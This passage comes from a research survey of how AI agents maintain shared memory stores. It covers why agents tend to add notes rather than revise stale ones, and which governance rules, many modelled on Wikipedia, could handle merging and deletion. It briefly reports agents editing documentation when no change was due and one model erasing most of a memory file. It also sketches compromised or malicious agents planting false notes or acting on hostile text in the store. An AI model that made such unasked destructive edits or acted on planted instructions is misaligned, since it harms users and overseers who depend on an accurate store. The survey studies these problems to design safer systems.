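AtomMem also starts every task with an empty store, so clutter from one task can't affect the next. Within a task, it assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, so if the attempt ends in the right answer, a useless note gets as much credit as the note that supplied the answer. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise method should exist but say that measuring the value of a single note is difficult.

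As training went on, AtomMem's model added, updated and deleted more notes and read from the store less. Because all three kinds of change increased, the share that were additions could have risen or fallen. The trained model scored 8.5 points higher on average than the same system without this training, so the new mix of operations suited its tasks.

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, use a reward with four parts:

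r = r₁ + r₂ + βr₃ + γr₄.

Here r₁ is the accuracy of answers based on the finished store, r₂ is the share of commands that ran correctly, and r₄ is the share of operations that another model judged valid. The compression term, r₃, is 1 minus the ratio of the store's length to the original text's length.

The compression term gives very little reward for removing any single note. If the original text has 20,000 tokens and a stale note has 20, removing the note raises r₃ by 0.001. With β at 0.05, the main setting, this raises the total reward by 0.00005. One more correct answer out of 100 questions adds 0.01, which is 200 times as much.

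A larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because the term rewards short stores whether the missing text was stale or useful. When Wang, Takanobu and colleagues raised the weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.4, the average store shrank from 7,900 tokens to 3,600, and the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.509.

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues also left material designed to test conflict resolution out of the training, because they considered the available datasets too artificial. The model therefore had little reason to learn what to do when a new fact contradicts an old one. It did learn to keep more. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model built stores averaging 3,900 tokens and scored 0.389. After training, its stores were twice as long and its score rose to 0.642.

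This is some evidence that training can lead a model to store more, but this model was storing too little before training. In one example, it had reduced several pieces of advice about noise in condominiums to one vague sentence, and after training it kept them as separate, detailed notes.

The figures for store length don't show how the mix of operations changed. Even Mem-α's fairly high share of modifications in *MINTEval* may be weak evidence that it revises stale notes, because part of its store is a short summary that the model can only rewrite. Some of the modifications may be routine updates to that summary.

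The best evidence that a model can, even without memory training, add more often than it revises comes from *Fortunate Recall* (2026), in which GPT-4.1-mini followed Memory-R1's published instructions without going through Memory-R1's training. Over 1,400 sessions it made 5,083 additions, 1,121 updates and 809 deletions, so 72.5% of its changes were additions. Another 58,398 operations changed nothing, probably largely because the model had to return the full list of notes each time, including unchanged ones.

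The 72.5% is close to the 76.8% average for the two trained systems in *MINTEval*. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the material was different and we don't know how many edits were due. But additions can clearly dominate without reinforcement learning on memory tasks. The result can't separate the effects of human text, ratings and instructions, because GPT-4.1-mini had been exposed to all three.

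Instructions can also become part of the training. *Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a model to manage notes. Under its tool descriptions, the model should update a note only when new information explicitly corrects or replaces the same stored fact, and use the create command for new facts. If the model doesn't recognize that an announcement about Dublin concerns the Frankfurt note, it should therefore add a new note.

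Some newer systems try to reward individual operations more precisely. The one in *Fine-Mem* (2026) generates questions about each chunk of text, so the model gets feedback before the task ends. That should help the model learn what to record, but it might not help much with stale notes. If a question is based on the Dublin announcement, the model gets rewarded for storing Dublin, whether or not the Frankfurt note is still there.

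*DeltaMem* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It rewards the state of the store itself, because later questions can't cover every note. After each conversation, the training compares the store with a target version, and this comparison makes up 80% of the reward. The rest depends on using the right format and on finding the existing notes that matter for an update or addition. A missed edit can therefore lower the reward even if no later question depends on it. However, the method needs good targets, which the system also generates. If a target keeps the Frankfurt note as current, the model learns to keep it too.

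## Whether tools, instructions and partial views produce the habit

An agent with no preference for adding could still fill a knowledge base with stale notes. It might never see the note that needs changing, an edit might take more steps than an addition, or its instructions might require it to log everything it does. All of these occur in real systems and probably cause many missed edits. But models with identical tools treat old notes very differently, so tools can't be the only cause.

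### Notes the agent never sees

Many systems search the store before the model chooses an operation. Yang and colleagues describe this order in Mem0, Memory-R1 and RMM. In RMM, the model either merges a new note with one of the closest matches or adds it separately. If the Frankfurt note isn't among the matches, the announcement about Dublin looks like a new fact, and adding it is the sensible choice.

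Suppose an agent's search finds the old note in 60% of the cases where one needs revising. Even if the agent revises every stale note it sees, it will miss the other 40% of needed revisions. If it recognizes the conflict in only 80% of the old notes it finds, it makes 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the needed revisions and misses 52%.

If this agent receives 100 facts, of which 50 are new and 50 change something in the store, it correctly adds 50, revises 24 and adds 26 that should have been revisions. Its insertion share is then 76%. Lee and colleagues found an average of 76.8% in *MINTEval*. The two figures are close only because of the numbers chosen here, but the example shows that such a share can arise without any preference for adding.

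Misses also compound. After one miss, the store has both the Frankfurt and Dublin notes, and the move to Stockholm makes both stale. A search with an independent 60% chance of finding each note finds both only 36% of the time.

AtomMem, which had the higher insertion share of the two systems in *MINTEval*, searches for existing notes before it reads the new text, so it is likely to miss relevant ones. According to Huo and colleagues, the model reads each chunk of text alongside up to six notes, fetched with a query from the previous step. The model can update a note only by its index number, so it needs to have the note in view. The prompt also discourages repeated changes to the query, on the grounds that if a note doesn't appear, "the entry does not exist in the knowledge base". With only six results, that will often be false, but it gives the model a reason to add a note instead of searching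 again for one to update.

Clean-up tends to miss the same notes that search misses. *MemCut* (2026) tests systems that try to forget a secret by removing notes that match the deletion request. In one simple search system, of the secrets a reader could still recover from the store, ordinary search missed 5% to 9% before the clean-up and, depending on the setting, 39% to 82% afterwards. The notes that survived were mostly ones that search had trouble finding.

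*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which notes to delete. The system made 26 deletions when it considered only those its updating model proposed, and 562 when it examined every archived note. The two runs may have covered different simulated patients, so the ratio is only rough. Wider searches also need a good test of what to remove. One simple rule, based on whether a note was still relevant in time, would have removed 264 of 617 notes that the system should never delete.

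Search doesn't fully explain the habit, though. The results for LightMem and the deletion test by Tao and colleagues showed that systems often leave an outdated note in place even when they can see it.

### What an edit costs

Changing a note often takes more information than adding one. The table shows four of the commands in Anthropic's memory tool.

| Command | What the agent must supply | What causes an error |
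|---|---|---|
| Create a file | A path and the text | The file already exists (developers may allow overwriting instead) |
| Insert text | A path, a line number and the text | The line number is out of range |
| Replace text | A path, the old text exactly as it appears, and the new text | The old text doesn't match, or appears more than once |
| Delete a file | A path | The file doesn't exist |

The rule that the old text must appear only once makes clutter harder to clean up. If a file has the line "Region: Frankfurt" in two places, a request to replace that line fails until the agent quotes enough of the surrounding text to identify one of them, while inserting "Region: Dublin" works the first time. The tool also cuts off files longer than 16,000 characters, so the agent may need another request to see the old line.

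*Uni-Mem* has a similar imbalance. Its model can create a note by supplying only the text, but to update one it must first run a search to get the note's ID and then write out the full replacement.

For current models, replacing text may be only slightly harder mechanically than adding it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that the memory tool uses the same kind of text-editing commands that Claude uses to edit code. An agent that routinely makes exact replacements in code should be able to make them in notes. Counting how often agents insert new text after a replacement fails would show whether the extra difficulty matters.

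Risk may matter more than effort. In *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025), a study of how people manage their files, deletion was rare, and people who deleted more had more trouble finding things. This correlation may arise because people with messy files delete more. But the paper's explanation, that deletion takes effort, is risky and brings little feedback, also fits an agent that gains nothing in its current task from removing a stale note. The paper recommends reversible deletion. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes an agent memory in which updates create new versions and deleted notes can be recovered, so a mistaken edit does little more harm than a mistaken addition.

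Some designs don't let the agent edit at the moment it learns of a change. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), most memory systems changed nothing when users asked them to forget something. LightMem couldn't act on these requests during the conversation because it updates and merges notes in a separate stage. A-MEM, which has a step that overwrites notes, scored highest of the memory systems on requests to forget a single fact, with 46.2 out of 100 using GPT-5.6-Luna. Mem0 scored zero with the same model. But the choice of model mattered as much as the design, so a suitable command doesn't ensure that the model will use it well.

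### Small changes in large chunks

Lee and colleagues suggest that small changes can be easy to miss in large chunks of text. To revise its notes, a system has to spot the change and work out which note it affects, whereas adding a note only requires summarizing what it has read.

The harness could do the comparison instead, by showing the agent only the lines that changed, as version control software does. Running the same agent once with full revisions and once with only the changed lines would show how many insertions this problem causes. Huo and colleagues varied AtomMem's chunks from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and accuracy stayed between 65.7% and 66.9%. But the facts in their tasks seldom conflicted, so the agent had few small changes to miss in a large chunk.

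Chunking also affects the insertion share because the first chunk arrives when the store is empty. In *MINTEval*'s state-tracking material, each system received 15 facts at a time from a series that averaged 42 updates, so more than a third of the facts arrived when there were no earlier notes to revise. This may explain part of the high insertion share on material where the changes are short and explicit.

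### Instructions for and against adding

Anthropic's memory tool comes with a standing instruction to record progress, which favors adding. Its description also includes an instruction to keep the directory organized, and developers who still see clutter can add "Do not create new files unless necessary." That wording limits the number of files, but stale lines can still build up inside them. The Spring AI Community's memory tools also include editing and deleting, but their documentation describes a long-term store that grows over time and holds facts worth keeping forever.

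*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent attempts tasks and another, the maintainer, records what worked and what failed in a wiki. After each round, the maintainer must write a log entry, even if it has found no new patterns. The prompt recommends changing existing pages by appending new evidence and replacing text that needs fixing. Appending requires only the new text, while replacing requires an exact match with the existing text. The maintainer has no command to delete a page.

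The same prompt has rules against clutter. Pages should have 10 to 30 lines, and the maintainer should update existing pages with new evidence and must not create duplicates. But an update can just add another paragraph at the bottom of a page. The maintainer also receives the whole wiki, so if it leaves a stale passage in place, that isn't because a search failed to find it.

Wen and Ku's wiki rules in *Knowledge Compounding* also both encourage and restrict revision. Every new page needs an entry in the index and a link from another page, so creating one takes at least three writes, while a revision can take just one. But the agent is allowed to write to only five pages about particular things or ideas in each task. If one source can affect 10 to 15 pages, as Karpathy estimates, this limit would leave at least half of them unrevised. The limit may not always hold, since the first document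 in Wen and Ku's trial produced eight such pages.

Their most worrying rules apply when someone repeats a question. The system must use the stored answer, and it may search the web only if the wiki has none. If the wiki still places the invoicing service in Frankfurt, the system doesn't search and so doesn't discover the mistake. When the agent does search, the rules say it should append its findings to the relevant page, but Wen and Ku report that it merged new facts into the existing text instead. The system also has a daily check and a weekly merge, which could catch the outdated region only if a newer source has already reached the wiki.

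A limit on note length can also encourage adding. In *Memory-R2*, a note can have at most 20 words, and an update must not remove earlier facts. A note that lists every region the service has used will run out of room after a few moves, and the next region will need a new note.

Instructions to revise don't always work. AtomMem's prompt includes instructions to modify notes more often instead of relying on additions, and to delete duplicates. If Lee and colleagues used that prompt, the model mostly added notes despite these instructions.

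A firm limit on the size of the store may have more effect. Huo and colleagues capped AtomMem's store at 20 notes, discarded any beyond that, and retrained the model with a prompt that encouraged deletion. During training, updates and deletions became more frequent and creations less frequent. But the cap, the prompt and the training changed together, so the cap may not be the main cause. The rule for which notes to discard also matters. In one of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to consolidate lessons, the oldest notes are dropped first when the store is full, so each addition removes an old note whether or not it is still true.

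### Stopping at the first plausible page

Software documentation is a shared knowledge base that agents already maintain. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 292 documentation tasks from open-source projects, each of which begins with a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. The agent should update the documentation in 205 tasks and leave it alone in the other 87.

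The researchers audited 1,267 patches and the steps that led to them. In 30.1% of cases, the agent stopped searching after finding the first plausible page to edit and didn't check other pages the change affected. A smaller share, 13.3%, were labeled as updating one page while leaving a related one stale. So stopping early was common, but it didn't always leave an obvious contradiction.

The agents could search and read the entire repository. The amount of material doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since doubling the number of pages lowered the score by only about one point, which could be chance. The agents didn't put more effort into harder tasks. They seem to have lacked a good rule for when to stop looking, and a better search tool alone wouldn't fix that. A checklist of affected pages might help, but Liu and colleagues tried extra instructions and checks only informally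 and didn't compare them with a baseline.

Many agents also edited when they shouldn't have. Once an agent had decided to edit, it tended to look for somewhere to put the text without reconsidering whether the documentation needed a change. The table shows the agents' decisions on 117 tasks that the researchers kept private.

| Harness | Model | Edited when an update was due | Left alone when none was due |
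|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 57.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% | 48.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 96.3% | 28.6% |
| OpenCode | GLM 5.2 | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.8 Max | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.7 Code | 91.5% | 60.0% |

Within each harness, models differed by 20 to 29 points in how often they correctly left the documentation alone. This measure covers only 35 tasks with one attempt each, so a gap of 20 points is seven tasks. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers sometimes inferred that no update was due when none followed within 90 days. Two authors work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents. No model ran in more than one harness, so the results can't show how much the harness contributed.

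### The same tools with different models

*MEME* (2026) comes closest to showing how the model affects writing when the tools stay the same. Each agent keeps its notes in one file, which it can either append to or overwrite completely. In sessions where a fact changed or needed deleting, GPT-5, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 overwrote the file 95% to 100% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always appended. All four had the same commands, so the tools alone can't explain GPT-4.1-mini's habit.

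Models that overwrote the file did not always revise it well. In one case, GPT-5 read a file of 32 entries and replaced it with only the four newest, which erased the record of how the user commuted to work. GLM-5.1 kept earlier entries when it rewrote the file, so outdated values remained. The tools made both outcomes more likely, because neither the append command nor the overwrite command can edit an individual line. A model that appends in such a harness avoids the kind of loss that GPT-5 caused.

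Anthropic reports a similar difference between models playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 files at the same point, organized into directories. This suggests that newer models keep tidier notes, but some of the improvement may come from the tools. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* points out that the harness changed over time, including its limits on memory files.

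### Separating the model from the harness

A proper test would run every model in every harness, with the same stream of facts and the due edits labeled in advance. The harnesses should differ in one respect at a time:

- whether the agent relies on search or always sees the note that needs changing
- whether an edit needs an exact match or only a note's ID
- whether the instructions call for a log, call for tidying or mention neither

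The test should also record whether the old note was in the model's context when it wrote the new one, to separate edits the agent had no chance to make from edits it could have made but didn't. *Keep It InMind* (2026) makes the same distinction for reading, by checking separately whether a stored fact reached the model and whether the model used it.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) provides a way to divide up the results. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model (SS_M), the harness (SS_H), particular pairings of the two (SS_MH) and repeated runs. The harness share is

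(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T,

where SS_T is the total variation. Suppose model A misses 60% of due edits when it relies on search and 20% when it always sees the old note, while model B misses 50% and 10%. If repeated runs give identical results, the harness share is 94%. If model A instead misses 60% and 55%, and model B misses 15% and 10%, the harness share is about 1%.

Several studies have run such comparisons, but they measured task success instead of missed edits, and their results conflict. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. But in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. The models in the first study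 scored within five points of each other in every harness, so changing the model added little variance. The estimated benefit of a particular pairing also depends on which other models are included. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses, and leaving out one model reduced the estimated benefit of pairing GLM-5.3-Flash with the Goose harness from 4.6 points to 1.9.

A partial view can also affect one model and not another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed rules for banking conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer, but in 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. Testing only one model could therefore give a misleading answer about whether search causes missed edits.

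Training and tools may be hard to separate even in a full comparison, because developers often train models inside a particular harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. A model trained in a harness where adding was the easiest option might keep adding even after it gets better tools. The comparison could detect this only if it included versions of each model from before and after that training.

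## Who should merge and delete when many agents share a store

On Wikipedia, anyone can write a page, change it or merge it into another, but only administrators can delete one. Researchers who let agents maintain shared documents have mostly had a person approve each change instead. Their systems mainly add text, so there is little direct evidence on who should prune a store that many agents use.

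### Deleting someone else's note

Suppose the invoicing service has moved to Paris and an agent finds a note that reads "Keep the invoicing backups in Frankfurt." The note looks like a leftover from before the move, so the agent deletes it. But another agent wrote it because a customer's contract requires backups in Germany. The agent that deleted the note couldn't have known this, and a different agent will be at work when someone moves the backups.

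A recorded reason would have prevented the mistake. Wikipedia asks editors for one in the edit summary, a short comment on what an edit does and why. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes these summaries as the first thing moderators see when they decide whether to accept an edit, yet many are missing or incomplete. Commercial language models wrote better summaries than human editors did, so agents should be able to supply reasons easily. But an agent has to write the summary when it makes the edit, while it can still see the contract.

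Sharing also weakens the incentive to prune. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens to remove a duplicate that would have added 100 tokens to each of 50 later tasks. The store's users save 3,000 tokens overall, but if 50 different agents do those tasks, the one that removed the duplicate recovers only 100 of its 2,000. Unless someone assigns the work, each agent does better by leaving it to the others.

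### How Wikipedia divides the work

Wikipedia's page on deletion and deletionism gives vandalism and censorship as the reasons for restricting deletion. If anyone could delete pages directly, large parts of the encyclopedia could be unavailable at any given time. The table shows the main procedures, based on copies of the rules from 2022 to 2024.

| Procedure | Who can use it | Protection against mistakes |
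|---|---|---|
| Tag a problem | Any editor | The text stays in place |
| Merge two pages | Any editor | The old address leads to the merged page, and others can reverse the merge |
| Proposed deletion, for uncontroversial cases | Any editor proposes, an administrator deletes | A single objection within seven days stops it |
| Deletion discussion | Any editor can argue, an administrator deletes | It lasts at least seven days, and the page stays if there is no consensus |
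| Speedy deletion, for obvious cases | Any editor requests, an administrator deletes | The page must meet a listed criterion |
| Expiry of drafts | An administrator deletes | The draft must have gone six months without an edit |

Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, editors should improve, merge or redirect a page instead of deleting it if that would solve the problem. They also shouldn't use deletion to settle a dispute about what a page says. A deleted page disappears from public view along with its history, but administrators can still read and restore it. If a page was deleted because nobody objected to its proposed deletion, any editor can later have it restored by asking.

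Wikipedia's deletion rules assign the burden of proof according to the possible harm. Normally, an editor can stop a proposed deletion by removing the tag, without giving a reason. If a biography of a living person has no sources, the tag has to stay until someone adds a reliable one, and an administrator may delete the page after seven days if nobody does. A store for agents could make the same distinction by keeping an unsourced note on code style until someone objects, while perhaps deleting an unsourced note on who may approve payments unless someone can support it.

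Merging is much less formal. According to Wikipedia's merging guideline, an editor who thinks a merge is uncontroversial can carry it out without permission. The editor copies the useful content to one page, turns the other into a redirect and records where the text came from. Wikipedia's page of proposed article mergers separates these easy cases from merges that need discussion and harder ones that need an uninvolved editor. For duplicate pages, Wikipedia's newer guidance is to merge the more recent page into the older one.

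A merge can still destroy information. Wikipedia's "Merge what?" page warns that merging sometimes amounts to deletion, for instance if editors of the receiving article see too little overlap between the two subjects. The page also describes articles that wait many months to be merged after editors have agreed to merge them. Nobody had the job of carrying out those merges.

### Tags, backlogs and bots

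Maintenance tags let an editor who notices a problem pass it on to someone with the time or knowledge to fix it. They warn readers in the meantime, but the wait can last years. In March 2026, Wikipedia's list of cleanup categories still included an article tagged in December 2008 as needing an update and seven tagged in November 2007 as needing fact-checking.

Organized work can shrink such a backlog. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's newspaper, reports that the number of articles tagged for missing sources fell from more than 314,000 fifteen years ago to about 39,000 at the start of a drive in March 2026. The organizers credit their regular drives with a key part of this drop of about 88%. Because the drives fixed articles by adding sources, they are evidence that a community can clear assigned maintenance work, but not that it is good at removing text.

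Wikipedia also relies heavily on bots to fill gaps in its human workforce, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for the site. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, cite a classification of bots into nine roles, including fixing errors, tagging pages, archiving and notifying people. Editors have to approve a bot before it runs. Some anti-vandalism software queues suspicious edits, and a person decides whether to reverse them. Bots that reverse edits on their own have driven away well-meaning newcomers, but that problem matters less in a store that only agents edit.

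Librarians face a similar problem when shelves fill up. Their written criteria for withdrawing books typically include the book's age, the time since anyone borrowed it, its condition and whether a newer edition has replaced it. Librarians usually use age and lending records to pick out books to examine before deciding whether to withdraw them, because a local history that nobody has borrowed in ten years may be the only copy in the region.

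### What agents can copy

Software alone can handle much of this. A store can keep page histories, redirect readers from a merged note to the new one, log deletions and require a reason for each. It can also hide a deleted note from ordinary searches for a while before erasing it.

*Beyond Memory*, by Saboia Moreira and Sweet, describes a wiki template with a small example of such rules. Every log entry names both the person and the agent behind it. The person's name comes from the version control settings, so the model can't invent one. The setup for Claude Code lets the agent save changes to its local copy without asking, but doesn't give it standing permission to publish them. The researchers had only one kind of coding agent working in a live shared project, so they couldn't yet test how well these rules hold up when different agents write to the same wiki.

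Waiting periods are harder to copy. A seven-day wait protects a Wikipedia page because people watch pages they care about. Most agents start when someone gives them a task and stop when it ends, so a week could pass without any agent seeing a proposal to delete a note. A store could instead show the proposal to every agent that retrieves the note, and delete the note only after a set number of them have read the proposal without objecting. That still wouldn't protect notes that agents rarely need.

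Deciding merges and deletions by discussion is even harder. Wikipedia's administrators are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, which works best when participants know different things. Ten agents that run the same model and read the same store may all fail to see why the backups have to stay in Frankfurt, so their agreement would add very little to the judgment of one.

Reputation doesn't carry over easily to agents either. Zhou, Cho and Terveen interviewed 16 editors who had used language models on Wikipedia. Experienced editors knew how to make the text fit the community's norms and generally got a good response, while newcomers often had their work rejected. An editor with 50,000 edits has a record that others can judge and a reputation to lose. A store could track how often others reverse each agent's edits, but an update to the model or the harness would make the old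 record a poor guide to the agent's future edits.

### Models that edited too much

In an early test on Wikipedia text, a language model revised too much, so reviewers need to do more than push models to revise. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, gave GPT-4, a leading model when they ran the tests in 2024, 200 passages that human editors had corrected for biased language. They asked it to make each passage neutral under Wikipedia's rules, using four versions of the instructions.

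GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the human editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 cut. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the model also rewrote other parts of the passage.

| Average per passage, leaving out common words such as "the" | GPT-4 | Human editors |
|---|---|---|
| Words added | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Words removed | 5.8 | 2.4 |

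The model removed more than twice as many words as people did, but it also added more than it removed, while people did the reverse. A model can therefore revise existing text freely and still make a page longer. However, this model was explicitly asked to change the text, as in the deletion test by Tao and colleagues.

Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, but it removed 67% of the words the editors had removed, down from 77%.

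The results also suggest that a reviewer who doesn't know a store's conventions might approve unnecessary changes because the new text reads well. When 147 members of the public compared rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged the model's version more neutral than the human editor's about 70% of the time. They also tended to find it more fluent.

### WiNELL

Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *WINELL*, trained a model on human edits to make it more restrained. Their system, WiNELL, suggests updates to existing Wikipedia articles and leaves the decision to human editors. It works in three stages:

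1. A model reads the article and writes criteria for what belongs in each section.
2. Agents search the news for new facts. For each fact, one of them compares it with the relevant section and decides whether to ignore it, add it or use it to replace existing text. The result guides the next search.
3. A smaller model, trained on past Wikipedia edits, rewrites the affected paragraph.

In a separate test of the editing model, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B changed about 50 words per paragraph, compared with 73 for GPT-4o and 63 for human editors. It included about as many of the important facts as GPT-4o (92% against 91%) and much less of the source's commentary (19% against 53%). After filtering their data, the researchers had fewer than 2,000 edits for training and testing. Over-editing therefore seems fairly easy to reduce when a store has a good record of past edits to train on.

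Finding the right updates was harder. The researchers ran WiNELL on 45 popular articles, using news from 2024, and compared its suggestions with more than 1,400 factual edits that people made that year. The suggestions covered 34.4% of the facts in those edits, but only 15.4% if the fact also had to be in the same section. When WiNELL received the sources that the human editors had cited, these figures rose to 62.2% and 30.6%. Much of the problem was therefore search, and part of it was choosing where to put a fact. An agent that puts a new region in the wrong section may leave the old one in the section where readers look for it.

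Five experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed 100 of WiNELL's suggested edits. They accepted 68 unchanged, accepted 29 with revisions, and rejected 3. That is a good result for a system whose suggestions people check, but if WiNELL had published the edits directly, nearly a third would have needed correction or removal.

The comparison with human edits provides little evidence about pruning. To identify factual updates, the researchers looked for edits that added a new source, so an edit that only removed an outdated sentence wouldn't have counted. The score also depended on whether WiNELL's suggestions contained the new facts, with no penalty for leaving the old ones in place.

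### Reviewing facts before text

A reviewer who sees only changed words has to work out which facts they affect. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) proposes showing the facts separately.

Their system breaks the document and the new sources into short factual claims. It drops new claims that the document already covers, assigns relevant missing ones to a section, and flags any that conflict with the document. A model then rewrites only the sections that receive new claims. The reviewer gets a list of the proposed claims and conflicts, along with the changes to the text.

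Martin and Van Durme tested this by adding facts from other language editions to English Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a method adapted from WiNELL, which rewrites sections directly from the sources, and with one that uses extracted claims without filtering them.

| Measure | Rewriting from sources | Unfiltered claims | Knowledge pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts added | 72% | 79% | 89% |
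| Original facts kept | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Claims supported by the sources | 84% | 85% | 88% |
| Separate changes to approve | 14.7 | 25.3 | 11.2 |
| Length compared with the original | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

Filtering the claims made the edits more complete and grouped them into fewer places. But in a second test, on updating reports with new documents, filtering would have given a reviewer more changes to approve than direct rewriting (20.5 compared with 12.5).

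The articles more than doubled in length. That was appropriate here, because the task was to add missing facts and the system left 97% of the original text untouched. But the added text may have made models less accurate on questions that the original English articles could already answer. They scored 92.0% on these questions with the originals and 87.7% with the longer versions. On questions about the added facts, their scores rose from 29.5% to 69.2%.

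How the system handles conflicts matters most for stale notes. No human reviewers took part, so the system left every conflicting claim out of the rewrite. In a test built around contradictory sources, this kept the reports more accurate than direct rewriting, with 81% of claims supported compared with 67%. But in the invoicing example, the announcement about Dublin would conflict with the page that lists Frankfurt, and the page would stay unchanged until someone resolved the conflict. If nobody reviews the queue, a system like this adds every new fact except those that contradict an existing page, so outdated information stays in place.

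The researchers also didn't test whether a list of claims makes reviewers faster or more accurate, which is the main reason for having one.

### A documentation system in use at Amazon

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes agents that maintain the documentation of an Amazon service for analyzing experiments. They use support tickets to find what the documentation lacks. When a user asks a question, one agent drafts an answer from the documentation alone, and the engineer on duty decides how to resolve the ticket. Another agent compares the draft with the engineer's resolution and records any missing information in a shared list. A third agent drafts and checks a fix, which a person must approve before it is added.

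In one case, a user's analysis job had disappeared. The agent suggested that the job might be hidden from the default view. The engineer knew that a scheduled update had restarted the machine and that the restarted job had hit an undocumented time limit. Comparing the two answers showed what to add.

Over 43 days, the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. When a gap came up again, the system added the ticket to the existing entry and raised a counter instead of creating a second entry. It did this for 11 gaps, so it updated existing records as it should, at least in its own work list.

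To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 earlier tickets again using the updated documentation. In a blind comparison, a panel of three models preferred the new answer in 25 cases (71.4%). The test covered only tickets where the agent had lacked confidence the first time, and it didn't include new questions on the same topics.

More than 90% of the gaps were missing information, not outdated text. Adding was therefore the right response most of the time, and a high share of insertions in this system would not indicate a fault. But the detection method probably affected the mix, because users file tickets when they can't find an answer and may not notice when the answer they find is out of date. A separate agent watched for code changes to catch outdated pages, but it recorded no gaps during the trial. It could check only the 21 documents that someone had linked to the relevant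 code.

The system can revise outdated, contradictory and ambiguous pages, but none of its five categories covers a duplicate page or one that should be deleted. The agent drafted each fix in under five minutes, but Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the fixes for approval. Most of the 92 gaps were marked as fixed in a single batch at the end of the trial.

### Four ways to assign authority

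No study has compared ways of assigning authority over the same store. The table lists the likely weaknesses of four of them, inferred from how each works.

| Who decides | Mistaken deletion | Conflicting edits | Malicious notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every writer | Likely, because a writer may not know why a note exists | Common in a busy store | One compromised agent can remove true notes or add false ones |
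| A dedicated curator | Less likely if the curator sees the history, but one bad rule can affect the whole store | Rare | The curator reads hostile text and has the power to act on it |
| Reviewed proposals | A reviewer can stop it | The note may change while the proposal waits | A reviewer can catch them by checking the source |
| Automatic expiry | Likely for notes that people need rarely | None between writers | They last until they expire, or longer if use renews them |

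The advantage of letting every writer delete notes is that an agent can act on a change as soon as it learns of it. Most of that advantage remains if agents can supersede notes but not erase them. Version checks like those in Anthropic's service can handle collisions. But superseding doesn't protect against a malicious agent, which could mark the true region as out of date and add a false one.

A dedicated curator solves the problem of merging and deleting being nobody's job. Tang and colleagues give their wiki maintainer the full logs of what other agents did, and it keeps a page on which skills the system tried and how they turned out. It therefore has more information about why a note exists than an ordinary writer does. A curator can also work on a schedule, as in the clean-up passes some developers offer. But the curator will read any text that an attacker gets into the store. Saboia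 Moreira and Sweet acknowledge that the checks in their wiki target an agent's own mistakes and don't catch hostile instructions in the material it reads.

Human review protects best against mistakes and attacks, but it doesn't scale well. If 100 agents each propose five changes a day and each change takes two minutes to check, one day's changes take almost 17 hours to review. The reviewer will either fall behind, which leaves stale notes in place, or approve changes without reading them. A second model could do the first check, but if it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the changes, it will miss the same mistakes.

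Expiry needs no reviewer, and it suits notes that have a natural end, such as a warning about an outage. For other notes, age is weak evidence that they are obsolete. Xiong and colleagues could delete rarely used records with little loss, but those records were examples of similar tasks and could substitute for each other, unlike the only note on a customer's contract. An expiry date is safer if it triggers a check before the note is deleted.

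A team can combine these arrangements according to how hard a mistake would be to undo. Any agent could add a note, supersede one or merge duplicates, if it gives a reason and the store keeps the old text. A curator could work through tagged and expired notes. A person would then need to approve only permanent deletions and changes to notes that control money or access, which would keep the approval queue short enough to read.

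Leaked passwords and personal data need a faster route, because the harm comes from leaving them in place. Wikipedia makes a similar exception for copyright violations, which administrators can delete even if an earlier discussion decided to keep them. An agent that finds a password in a shared store should be able to hide the note from other readers at once, and a person should then decide whether to erase it.
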